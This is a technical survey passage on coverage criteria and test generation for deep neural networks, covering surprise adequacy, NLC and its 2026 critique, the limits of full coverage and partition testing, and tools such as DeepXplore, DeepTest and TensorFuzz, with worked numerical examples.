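Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed surprise adequacy, which measures how far an input's activation trace, the list of activations it produces, lies from the traces of the training data. They reason that a network is more error-prone on unfamiliar inputs, so a good test suite should range from familiar to very unfamiliar inputs.

They propose two scores. The likelihood-based score estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new trace, by placing a small bell curve on each training trace and averaging their heights at the new point:

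LSA(*x*) = −log(estimated density at *x*'s trace)

The score is high in regions of activation space that contain few training traces. To reduce computation, Kim, Feldt and Yoo use only one layer and drop neurons whose activations barely vary.

The distance-based score is for classifiers. Suppose the network labels a new image "cat". The tester finds the closest training image that the network also labels "cat", and then the training image closest to that one that the network labels as something else. The score is the first distance divided by the second:

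DSA(*x*) = (distance from *x* to the nearest "cat") / (distance from that "cat" to the nearest non-cat)

If the two distances are 3 and 6, the score is 0.5. If the new image were 9 away from the nearest "cat", the score would be 1.5. Dividing by the second distance accounts for how close the categories are to each other. Steering a car doesn't involve categories, so Kim, Feldt and Yoo don't use this score for driving networks.

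Surprise coverage turns either score into a percentage. The tester picks an upper bound, divides the range from zero to the bound into equal buckets, and counts the share of buckets that the tests reach. With a bound of 2 and four buckets, tests scoring 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 reach two buckets, or 50%. The bound is necessary because an input's score can be arbitrarily high. A photograph of a traffic sign would score high on an animal classifier but be of little use in testing it.

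The scores can help distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones. Kim, Feldt and Yoo trained simple detectors on the scores of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial images, then tested the detectors on 9,000 of each. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation, the best detectors reached 100% for handwritten digits and 94.53% for small photographs. This supports using the score to assess single inputs, but it doesn't establish that a test suite is better if it fills more buckets.

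### Tracing causes through the connections

Causality-aware coverage, introduced in 2023, has one target for each connection between neurons in neighbouring layers. A connection is covered if the activations from the tests are enough to detect statistically that the first neuron influences the second. This is difficult because activations within a layer tend to rise and fall together, so a neuron may appear influential only because others in its layer are.

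As Ren and colleagues describe the criterion, the tester examines the connection from neuron *x* to neuron *y* by first computing the covariance of *x* with each other neuron that feeds *y*, which measures how far the two vary together. The tester then reduces each of those neurons' activations in proportion to its share of the total covariance. If two neighbours have covariances of 3 and 1 with *x*, the first keeps 25% of its activation and the second 75%. The tester recomputes *y* from the adjusted values and runs a statistical test of whether *x* and *y* are still related. This adjustment tries to remove the effect of changes in neighbours that stay on, which SS ignores.

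The method requires one statistical test per connection, and two layers of 4,096 neurons have nearly 17 million connections between them. Ren and colleagues used only three layers of each network because earlier work had found three sufficient.

### NLC

NLC, short for neural coverage, treats a whole layer as the unit. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, which appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023, argue that neurons are unlike program statements because they process features jointly. They began with eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

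1. It describes a neuron's continuous output, without reducing it to on and off.
2. It takes account of correlations between neurons.
3. It reflects how a layer's outputs are distributed.
4. It responds to how densely the outputs cluster.
5. It can use knowledge from the training data.
6. It runs as matrix operations, which graphics processors do quickly.
7. It updates cheaply when a new test arrives.
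8. It has no settings for the tester to choose.

NLC's developers judged that it meets all eight requirements and that no earlier criterion does. They also wrote the requirements, so the perfect score is better read as a statement of NLC's design goals than as independent evidence.

For two neurons *i* and *j*, the covariance is the average, over all tests, of the product of their deviations from their own means:

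cov(*i*, *j*) = average of (*i*'s activation − *i*'s mean) × (*j*'s activation − *j*'s mean)

The covariance of two neurons is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which measures how spread out its activations are. For a layer of *m* neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all the covariances and divides by *m*². The network's NLC is the sum over its layers.

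In the three-neuron example used for the single-neuron criteria, tests A and B gave activations of 0.6 and 0.1 for neuron 1, 0.3 and 1.8 for neuron 2, and 4.5 and 1.5 for neuron 3. The covariances are:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.0625 | −0.1875 | 0.375 |
| Neuron 2 | −0.1875 | 0.5625 | −1.125 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.375 | −1.125 | 2.25 |

The absolute values add up to 6.25, and dividing by 9 gives an NLC of 0.69. The calculation needs no threshold or training range, but it depends on scale, so doubling every activation multiplies NLC by four.

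Variance can fall when a new test is close to the average, so Yuan and colleagues update the value only when a test raises it and discard the other tests.

They gave three kinds of evidence, the first of which concerned diversity. They compared the 10,000 test photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set with artificial suites made by adding faint random noise to only 100 of those photographs, and argued that the real test set is the most diverse. For the image classifier ResNet50, the table gives the coverage each suite added beyond the training data.

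| Criterion | 10,000 real photographs | 10,000 noisy copies of 100 | 100,000 noisy copies of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 2.15% | 2.52% | 4.54% |
| KMNC, *k* = 100 | 8.52% | 26.96% | 28.37% |
| Distance-based surprise coverage (buckets) | 146 | 307 | 426 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

NLC gave the real photographs the highest score and the smaller noisy suite the lowest. The order was the same for three image classifiers on each of two data sets, and for a text classifier whose artificial suites contained sentences with shuffled words. Most other criteria gave their highest scores to the largest suite, so their scores depended more on the number of tests than on the variety of the tests.

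Yuan and colleagues also tested the criteria on adversarial examples. On the same network, NLC was 1.0 for the ordinary test set and 2.4 and 22.9 for two sets of adversarial examples, whereas NC was highest for the ordinary test set. NBC also rose for adversarial examples, so they ran a control. They changed 1,000 test images by the same adversarial methods but kept only changes that left the network's answer the same and so caused no new mistakes. For one of the two methods, NBC was still 3.33%, against 0% for the full test set. NLC stayed below its value for the test set.

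Finally, they used the criteria to guide a program that repeatedly alters images and keeps the promising ones. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 images produced using NLC, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 produced by random alteration.

### What the criteria cost

Yuan and colleagues also timed the criteria on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet50, after rewriting the older criteria to run as matrix operations. The comparison below combines their timings with Ren and colleagues' analysis of memory.

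| Criterion | What the tester must store | Time |
|---|---|---|
| NC | 1 value per neuron | 2.3 s |
| NBC | 3 values per neuron | 2.4 s |
| SNAC (strong neuron activation coverage) | 3 values per neuron | 2.3 s |
| KMNC | *k* + 2 values per neuron | 8.3 s |
| TKNC (top-*k* neuron coverage) | 1 value per neuron | 3.6 s |
| TKNP (top-*k* neuron patterns) | Every pattern seen so far | 431.5 s |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | Traces of the training data | 37.3 s |
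| Surprise coverage, distance-based | Traces of the training data | 432.5 s |
| NLC | Square of each layer's size, added up | 4.4 s |
| Causality-aware coverage | As NLC, for the chosen layers | not timed |
| SS | 1 value per neuron and per connection | not timed |
| Combinatorial and path coverage | Exponential in the size of the combination | not timed |

SS needs little memory, but the tester must compare tests in pairs, and a suite of 10,000 tests contains about 50 million pairs. Yuan and colleagues judged SS infeasible for modern networks and left it out.

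Surprise coverage is slow to compute when the training set is large. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images, the distance-based version took more than 12 hours for one test suite, compared with a few minutes for the faster criteria. A later variant replaces the training traces with one covariance matrix per category, covering all neurons at once. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories and a ResNet50 with 27,560 neurons by Yuan and colleagues' count, the matrices hold about 760 billion values, which take up about 3 terabytes at four bytes each. NLC avoids this by keeping a separate, smaller matrix for each layer.

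### The 2026 review of NLC

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova et al., ICSE 2026) argues that NLC is not a coverage criterion. Two of the five researchers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped invent surprise adequacy, a rival measure, but readers can check most of the paper's objections with simple arithmetic.

If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two more tests, with activations of +5 and −5, lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, so the larger suite scores lower even though it includes both original tests.

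Yuan and colleagues' rule of updating only upward keeps the variance from falling, but makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the variance reaches 100 and the rule discards the other two tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the variance is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues measured how much input order matters by shuffling the test set 20 times for each of three networks on two data sets. The gap between the highest and lowest NLC was between 0.84% and 4.22% of the highest value on CIFAR-10, and between 7.46% and 10.42% on ImageNet. Ren and colleagues also noticed some randomness from input order when they tested language models. Differences of this size would not overturn the comparisons above, in which NLC for the real photographs was more than double that of either noisy suite, but they could reverse the order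 of two suites with similar NLC. Without shuffling, the value was identical every time, so a tester who always uses the same order gets a reproducible but still arbitrary number.

Another concern in the review is how NLC condenses the covariances. For example, two layers might each have three neurons with a variance of 4. In the first layer, neuron 1 has a covariance of 1 with neuron 2, and neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with neuron 3. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, and neuron 2 has zero covariance with both. The absolute values in each covariance matrix add up to 16, so NLC is the same for two different structures.

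Kim, Humbatova and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume over which the activations spread. It is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. They acknowledge that it is slower to compute and does not solve the problems of order and falling values. The determinant is also zero whenever the activations do not vary in some direction. It is 0 for tests A and B because the activations from two tests always lie on a line. A layer of 2,048 neurons would need at least 2,049 tests to score above zero, and one neuron that never switches on would keep the score at zero however many tests were run.

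Summing NLC over layers is also a problem. Covariances grow with the square of the activations, so a layer with large outputs can dominate the total. In ResNet50 on ImageNet, the last layer supplied 90.85% of the total, and its share was above 89% in every case the reviewers examined. Yuan and colleagues had set out to measure all layers, though one could defend the imbalance on the grounds that the last layers represent the most meaningful features. Reporting NLC separately for each layer would be an easy improvement, but two test suites might then each score higher on different layers, leaving the tester without an overall ranking.

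The reviewers' objections to the evidence are more debatable. They argue that Yuan and colleagues equated coverage with diversity, and that diversity depends on how one measures it. To support this, they compared activations from the CIFAR-10 test set with activations from noisy copies of 100 photographs. The two distributions were nearly the same when the 100 photographs were a random sample, but differed much more when all 100 came from one cluster of similar images. Small samples can therefore reproduce the overall spread of activations. But 10,000 different photographs contain objects and scenes that 100 photographs lack, and a tester who cares about those would reasonably prefer Yuan and colleagues' ranking.

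They also dispute that a suite is weak if its images cause no mistakes. They argue that adversarial changes push images towards the boundaries between categories, where a later version of the network might fail. They tested this on 101 mutants, which are copies of a network into which a tool had introduced typical developer errors. The ordinary test set exposed 44 mutants and the adversarially changed one exposed 46. A difference of two is enough for a counterexample, but it is weak support for ranking adversarially changed sets above ordinary ones.

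Kim, Humbatova and colleagues agree that thresholds distort continuous activations. They also call Yuan and colleagues' eight requirements valuable and their image-alteration experiment properly designed. They still consider NLC useful for guiding automatic test generators, apart from the problem of falling values. For future comparisons, they propose growing a suite step by step, so that each version contains the previous one and is therefore at least as strong. They also propose checking how the criteria respond to real or deliberately inserted faults.

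Yuan and colleagues' original paper addresses one of the objections, that NLC has no maximum. They chose not to set one because nobody can eliminate a network's mistakes, and a score of 100% would wrongly suggest that the tests had explored everything. NC, at a threshold of 0.2, reached 100% on ResNet50 with the CIFAR-10 training data alone, so it could not guide further testing. Yuan and colleagues advise developers to push NLC as high as they can, and they treat a variance that has stopped rising as a sign that the tests have nearly exhausted the network's behaviour. A plateau is a usable signal, but it may only mean that the tester's method of producing inputs has run out of new ones.

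### What a stopping rule needs

A tester who wants to stop at a certain coverage figure needs a criterion that is monotonic, order-independent and bounded. Monotonic means that adding tests never lowers the figure, and order-independent means that the same tests give the same figure in any order. The criterion must be bounded because a target such as 90% makes sense only if there is a known maximum.

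| Criterion | Monotonic | Order-independent | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, TKNC | yes | yes | yes |
| SS, combinatorial and path coverage | yes | yes | yes |
| Surprise coverage | yes | yes | only after the tester picks an upper bound |
| NLC, computed from all tests at once | no | yes | no |
| NLC, updated only upward | yes | no | no |

Criteria that count targets from a fixed list have all three properties, because a target stays hit when more tests are added. The maximum coverage may still be unreachable, as with NBC in ReLU networks.

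Kim, Humbatova and colleagues leave open whether a continuous measure without settings could have all three, and they suggest looking at measures of volume. The simplest version for one neuron is the distance between its lowest and highest activation so far. Activations of +10, −10, +5 and −5 give a distance of 20 in any order. Dividing by the width of the neuron's training range, and ignoring activations outside it, would give the measure a maximum. But if the training range ran from −10 to +10, the tests that produced +10 and −10 would reach 100% by themselves, and tests with activations in between could add nothing. To give credit for those tests, the range has to be cut into slices, as in KMNC, so the tester must again choose *k*.

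## What a fully covered network can still get wrong

A test suite can reach 100% coverage of a criterion's fixed list of targets even though the network violates its requirement, and this can happen with as few as two neurons. One input is enough to cover a target, but the requirement applies to every input that would hit that target.

### Full coverage from ten passing tests

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. It has two ReLU neurons, one that outputs x1 and one that outputs x2, and the network outputs 1.5 − x1 − x2. The specification requires that the network's output never be negative.

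The test (0.5, 0.5) gives an output of 0.5, so it passes. Both neurons activate above 0, so this one test gives 100% neuron coverage (NC) at a threshold of 0.

*k*-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) is harder to satisfy. Suppose each neuron's output ranged from 0 to 1 during training, and the tester divides that range into ten equal slices. The ten tests (0.05, 0.95), (0.15, 0.85) and so on up to (0.95, 0.05) each reach a new slice of both neurons, so together they cover all 20 slices and KMNC is 100%. The two inputs add up to 1 in every test, so the output is always 0.5 and all ten tests pass.

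But the input (0.9, 0.9) gives −0.3. The output is negative wherever the inputs add up to more than 1.5, which is a triangle in one corner of the input square. Its two short sides are 0.5 long, so its area is 0.125, and 12.5% of all inputs fail. Ten random tests would all miss the triangle with probability 0.875^10, or about 26%.

The diagonal tests are an unlucky set. If the tester picks ten random tests that together hit every slice of both neurons, the chance of missing the triangle falls to about 17%. Spreading tests over the slices therefore helps here, but every such suite has 100% coverage whether or not it finds the failures.

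A verifier finds the worst case at once. Neither neuron can exceed 1, so the output cannot fall below 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which the input (1, 1) produces. But one counterexample does not show how common failures are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) illustrates this with 34 ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks that violate one particular safety property. A verifier returns a single violation for each, but an algorithm that estimates the number of violations showed that at least 2.35% of the relevant inputs fail in one of the networks.

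A trained network can reach full NC just as early. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, the digit classifier LeNet-1 reached 100% at a threshold of 0 with two tests, because its neurons are on for most images. The researchers could still find many more images on which similar networks disagreed, and a tester who stopped at full coverage would have missed them.

### Combinations of slices

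The network in the example fails only when both activations are high, but KMNC counts each neuron's slices separately. The obvious fix is to cover every pair of slices. With ten slices per neuron, the two neurons have 100 pairs, or cells, and the diagonal tests reach only ten of them. Every input passes in 85 cells, practically every input fails in ten, and the other five contain a mixture, so any reasonable test of all 100 cells would expose the fault.

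A network with *n* neurons has 10^*n* combinations, so LeNet-4, with 148 neurons, has 10^148. Most of these may be impossible, but even a tiny fraction would be too many to test.

Covering every cell doesn't prove anything about the untested inputs within each cell, either. In the cell where both activations lie between 0.7 and 0.8, (0.71, 0.71) gives 0.08 and passes, while (0.79, 0.79) gives −0.08 and fails. Tests can also miss a smaller fault even when they cover every cell. If the output were 1.9 − x1 − x2, failures would occur only in half of the cell where both activations exceed 0.9. One random test in each of the 100 cells would miss them half the time, which is only somewhat better than the 61% for 100 random tests placed anywhere in the square.

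Finer slices shrink the cells that contain both passing and failing inputs, but don't eliminate them. With 100 slices per neuron and the original output, the line between passing and failing inputs still crosses 50 of the 10,000 cells.

### Inputs that are supposed to fail together

Testing one input per cell relies on an old idea called partition testing. The tester divides the inputs into classes and tries one or a few from each, assuming that the inputs in a class all succeed or all fail. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call such a class homogeneous. They argue that partition testing misses a failure because some class is mixed and the tester happened to pick only passing inputs from it.

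The assumption often holds in ordinary programs. Suppose a program should charge children under 12 half price, but the line that sets the child's price contains the wrong number. Every child's ticket is then wrong, and a single test of that branch exposes the mistake. If the programmer instead wrote "12 or under", only twelve-year-olds get the wrong price, so a test with a seven-year-old runs the same branch and passes. Someone reading the code can see the age limit and add tests on either side of it, so knowledge of the program can improve the classes.

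A class of inputs is perfect if the program handles all of them correctly or all of them incorrectly. Hamlet and Taylor get such classes by sorting inputs by both the output the program gives and the output it should give. One passing test from every nonempty class would prove the program correct, but the tester would have to know which classes are empty. For example, if a program reads three side lengths and names the type of triangle, a correct answer for one equilateral triangle doesn't rule out that the program also prints "equilateral" for some isosceles ones. Failing to find such a triangle doesn't prove that none exists. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that perfect classes amount to a proof of correctness, while classes that mix correctly and incorrectly handled inputs may leave the testing problem no simpler than before.

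They mainly object to using passing tests as a source of confidence. They consider classes valuable for finding failures when the tester builds them narrowly around likely mistakes. In the 1970s, Goodenough and Gerhart had asked for test criteria under which success would imply a correct program. Researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion meets Goodenough and Gerhart's requirements, according to *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997).

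Testers have much less reason to expect homogeneous classes in neural networks than in programs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, point out that networks have no obvious counterpart to the branches and paths that make inputs behave alike in a program. A neuron below the activation threshold can still influence the prediction, as Yuan and colleagues note, whereas a line of code that doesn't run has no effect on the result. In the two-input example, (0.7, 0.7) activates neither neuron at a threshold of 0.75, yet the two neurons together lower the output from 1.5 to 0.1.

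The edges of KMNC slices are also arbitrary. The ticket program's age limit comes from the pricing rule, but the edges of a slice depend on the lowest and highest activations in training and the tester's choice of *k*, so there's no reason for them to fall where correct answers turn into wrong ones. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), by four of the same researchers, reports that adversarial examples lie throughout the finely divided cells of image classifiers, so correct and wrong answers are widely mixed within them.

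### Features without a target

Coverage targets also come from the trained network, so there may be none for something the network failed to learn. If a pedestrian detector was trained only on daylight photographs, it may have no neuron that responds to the faint outline of a person at night, and a suite of daylight photographs could reach every target. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues more generally that high coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. This objection is strongest for KMNC, whose targets all lie inside the range of activations seen in training. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) has targets outside that range, but a network can also miss a pedestrian while all its activations stay within it.

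Programmers call this problem missing logic. If nobody wrote the branch for a leap year, no coverage tool can report that the tests skipped it. Hamlet and Taylor describe this kind of fault as the most common programmer mistake, and they recommend testing for it with classes of inputs drawn from the specification. For the pedestrian detector, the equivalent is a list of conditions such as darkness, rain and partial concealment, written without looking at the neurons.

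### Targets that no test can reach

Some coverage targets are impossible to reach. In the two-input example, every activation must stay between 0 and 1, which is also the training range, so NBC and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) are 0% for any test suite.

Ordinary programs have the same problem with dead code, meaning statements that no input can execute. Counting only the reachable statements would solve it, but Zhu and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a statement is reachable. For a ReLU network and a set of inputs described by linear constraints, an algorithm can decide reachability, but the amount of computation makes this difficult.

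To decide whether a neuron can exceed a threshold, a tester has to find an input that makes it do so or prove that none exists. This verification problem is NP-complete in general, but some cases are easy. If the example had a third neuron computing max(0, x1 + x2 − 2.5), simple bounds would show that it never switches on, because the inputs add up to at most 2. In deeper layers such bounds become loose, and the tester may have to consider many combinations of earlier neurons being on or off.

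A quicker search may not settle whether an uncovered neuron can be switched on. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a method that starts from an existing test and looks for a new input that switches on the neuron. It keeps every neuron in the earlier layers on or off as in that test, which turns the search into a linear program. Any solution is a new input that covers the neuron. If there is no solution, a different combination of earlier neurons may still switch it on, so a failed search does not justify removing the neuron from the list of targets.

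It is easier to check whether a single whole on/off pattern is reachable. Each neuron's state is a linear inequality once the states before it are fixed, so a pattern is reachable exactly when all its inequalities have a common solution. Many patterns are unreachable. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two inputs and one layer of 20 ReLUs, which has 1,048,576 conceivable patterns. Only 91 occurred within the input square. Most of the patterns are impossible because each neuron switches along a straight line, and 20 lines can cut a plane into at most 211 pieces.

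A tester often can't calculate what share of the reachable patterns a suite has covered, because the total is hard to compute. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting a network's linear regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so a fast general method almost certainly doesn't exist. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. The count also depends on how a region is defined. In the paper's example with six ReLUs, seven of the 64 conceivable patterns are reachable, but the number of regions ranges from three to seven across the six definitions in use.

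### When covering patterns becomes a proof

A criterion called safety coverage has one target for each reachable on/off pattern. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, rank it as stricter than NC and their own sign-sign criterion. But full safety coverage does not prove a network correct. In the two-input example, both neurons are on throughout the square except on the edges where an input is zero, so the test (0.5, 0.5) covers the only pattern and still passes.

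The proof comes from solving each pattern instead of sampling it. Suppose x1 and x2 may now run from −1 to 1. There are four patterns, and within each the output follows one linear formula:

| Neurons on | Output | One test | Its output | Lowest output in the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1.5 − x1 − x2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| first only | 1.5 − x1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| second only | 1.5 − x2 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
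| neither | 1.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The four tests pass and give 100% safety coverage. Solving a small linear program for the minimum in each pattern shows that the requirement nevertheless fails in the first pattern, though it holds in the other three. If the constant were 2 instead of 1.5, the minima would be 0, 1, 1 and 2, which would prove the requirement for every input in the larger square.

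This works only if the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, linear constraints describe both the inputs and the requirement, and the list of patterns is complete. Collecting patterns from tests can't guarantee a complete list, because a rare pattern may never turn up. Xu and colleagues' algorithm finds them systematically. It starts in one region, flips one neuron's inequality at a time, and uses a linear program to check whether there is a region on the other side. It repeats this from each new region until no unvisited neighbours remain, and proves the requirement by solving each region it visits.

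Whether it is practical to enumerate every activation pattern depends largely on the number of inputs. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 ReLUs and five inputs, so at most about 2.4 million of the layer's 2^50 (about 10^15) patterns can occur. A digit image has 784 inputs, enough for all 2^50 to be possible. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) applied a complete enumeration to ACAS Xu. The method computes every output that a network can produce from a given set of inputs, then checks whether any is unsafe. On a property with a large input range, it did worse than ReluVal, a tool that works with bounds, because there were so many linear regions to compute. However, a tester could reuse the results to check another property with the same inputs.

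*Learning to Split* (2025) describes verifiers that, like Reluplex, use bounds to avoid checking every pattern separately. In the four-pattern example, if the first neuron is off, the output is at least 0.5 whatever the second one does. This single bound proves the requirement for two patterns without a test in either.

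## Generating tests that raise coverage

A coverage report lists the targets that a test suite has missed, but not the inputs that would hit them. Test generators search for those inputs automatically. Most start from an ordinary input, change it repeatedly, and keep the versions that reach new targets. To find mistakes, a generator also needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right. Its inputs must also be realistic enough for a wrong answer to matter.

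### How DeepXplore searches

DeepXplore, the tool for which Pei and colleagues invented neuron coverage (NC), tests two or more networks that do the same task. It looks for inputs on which they disagree, so nobody has to label the inputs. The search runs as follows:

1. Take a seed, which is an unlabelled input that every network assigns to the same class.
2. Pick one network at random to be the dissenter. Add up the other networks' scores for the class and subtract λ1 times the dissenter's score. This total rises if the dissenter abandons the class while the others keep it.
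3. Pick a neuron that no saved test has activated and add λ2 times its output to the total.
4. Compute the total's gradient, which gives, for each number in the input, how fast the total would rise if that number rose. Training uses a similar calculation to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the input changes.
5. Alter the gradient where necessary so that the next step keeps the input realistic. Pei and colleagues call these rules domain-specific constraints.
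6. Multiply the gradient by a step size and add the result to the input. If the dissenter now disagrees with the others, save the input and record which neurons it activates. If not, pick another unused neuron and take another step.

The program works through new seeds until the saved tests reach the coverage that the tester asked for.

The search can be followed by hand with two small classifiers that each take one number, *x*, and score how likely it is to be "large". Classifier A's score is sigmoid(*x* − 1) and B's is sigmoid(*x* − 2), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means "large", so A classifies *x* as "large" when *x* > 1 and B does when *x* > 2. The seed is *x* = 3, B is the dissenter, λ1 is 1, the step size is 10, and there is no coverage term (λ2 = 0). The gradient is A's slope minus B's, and the slope of a sigmoid with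 score *s* is *s*(1 − *s*).

| *x* | A's score | B's score | A's slope | B's slope | Gradient | Change in *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.105 | 0.197 | −0.092 | −0.92 |
| 2.08 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.189 | 0.250 | −0.061 | −0.61 |
| 1.48 | 0.62 | 0.37 | | | | stop |

After two steps, A still classifies the input as "large" and B no longer does. DeepXplore saves 1.48 as a test, but the disagreement does not show which classifier is wrong. If the true limit for "large" is 1.2, B is wrong, and if it is 1.8, A is wrong. If it is 2.5, both classifiers are wrong at 2.2, but the search would never report that input because they agree on it.

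The result also depends on which network DeepXplore randomly picks as the dissenter. If it had picked A, the first step would have raised *x* to 3.92, and later steps would have moved it further from the only region where the two networks disagree.

The coverage term can also work against the search for disagreements. Suppose λ2 is 0.1 and the unused neuron's output rises by 1 for each unit increase in *x*. The gradient at the seed becomes −0.092 + 0.1 = 0.008, so *x* moves to 3.08 instead of 2.08.

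For an unused ReLU, however, the term may have no effect. If the neuron is off for the current input, a tiny change to that input leaves the neuron's output at zero, so the term's gradient is also zero and gives no search direction.

### DeepXplore's results

Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on fifteen networks, with 2,000 seeds each. It found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network and took less than a second on average to generate each one on a laptop. The lowest count was for a detector of malicious PDF files, and all three Android malware detectors reached 2,000.

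The constraints differed by task. For Android apps, DeepXplore could only add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. This left the program code unchanged, so a malicious app stayed malicious. One such app passed as harmless after DeepXplore added entries including permission to make phone calls.

For images, Pei and colleagues wrote constraints for lighting, a small rectangle that blocks part of the view, and specks of dirt on the lens. Apart from a set of sample pictures, all their image experiments used only the lighting constraint, which adds the same amount to every pixel. In those experiments, the gradient therefore determined only whether to make the image brighter or darker.

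To measure what the coverage term contributes, they generated tests for digit classifiers with the term switched off (λ2 = 0) and on (λ2 = 1), in three runs:

| Run | Disagreements, off → on | NC, off → on | Pixel distance from the seed, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 → 776 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 → 680 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 → 658 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 |

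Switching on the coverage term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The tests were 7% to 30% further from their seeds, and there were 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues interpret the greater distance as greater diversity. They accept having fewer disagreements because tiny changes to a single image can produce many with the same underlying cause.

That argument is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't support it well. Nobody counted the distinct causes. Under the lighting constraint, the distance mostly measures how much brighter or darker an image became, so two tests that are both much too bright would count as diverse.

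In a separate comparison, DeepXplore's tests covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of ordinary test inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. The small gain from the coverage term suggests that most of this advantage came from the other parts of the search, at least for the digits.

### Transforming real photographs

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three steering networks, each without a second network for comparison. The networks had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online education company. DeepTest changes road photographs with nine transformations: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain.

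DeepTest uses neuron coverage to choose among combinations of image transformations. It applies two transformations with random settings to a photograph and checks whether the result activates any new neurons. If so, DeepTest saves the image, continues from it, and gives those two transformations priority in later attempts. After a set number of failures, it moves on to another image.

Tian and colleagues compared this guided search with a set of 7,000 images, each made with a single transformation. Both started from the same 100 photographs. Rambo, one of the networks, consists of three smaller networks.

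| Network | NC of the 100 photographs | With 7,000 transformed images | With guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur (image part) | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, first part | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, second part | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, third part | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The guided search needed only 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. It raises neuron coverage efficiently, although part of the gain may come from stacking transformations, since none of the 7,000 images had stacked transformations.

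Tian and colleagues also checked whether NC changes with the network's behaviour by correlating each photograph's coverage with the steering angle. The correlation was 0.78 for Epoch but only about −0.1 for the other two. They treat all three correlations as support because each is statistically significant, but a correlation of −0.1 is too weak to help much in guiding a search.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

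Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any altered input that reaches new code and alters it again later, so small random changes add up. The technique has found many serious bugs in ordinary software. It needs no gradients, so it can also search for errors that provide no useful gradient.

Odena and Goodfellow (2018) adapted coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks in *TensorFuzz*. They considered neuron coverage too easy to satisfy, and recording every new list of activations would be useless because almost any input produces one. TensorFuzz instead finds the stored list closest to the new one and keeps the input only if the distance between them exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1 and (0, 0) as the only stored list, it drops an input with activations (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 away, and keeps one with (2, 0), which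 is 2 away. This measure can guide a search, but it has no fixed set of targets, so it can't give a percentage for how complete the search is. Storing only the activations of the last layer or the one before it was often enough.

Odena and Goodfellow first looked for numerical errors, in which a calculation returns "not a number" instead of a score. They deliberately put an unsafe formula in a digit classifier. The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the data set triggered the error. TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten runs, while ten random searches of 100,000 samples each did not.

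TensorFuzz compared a classifier that uses 32-bit numbers with a copy cut to 16 bits, a common way to reduce the computing resources a network needs. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. With a limit on how much any pixel could change, TensorFuzz found a nearby input on which they disagreed for 70% of the images it tried, while random search with the same number of changes found none. TensorFuzz also had some success fuzzing a small language model.

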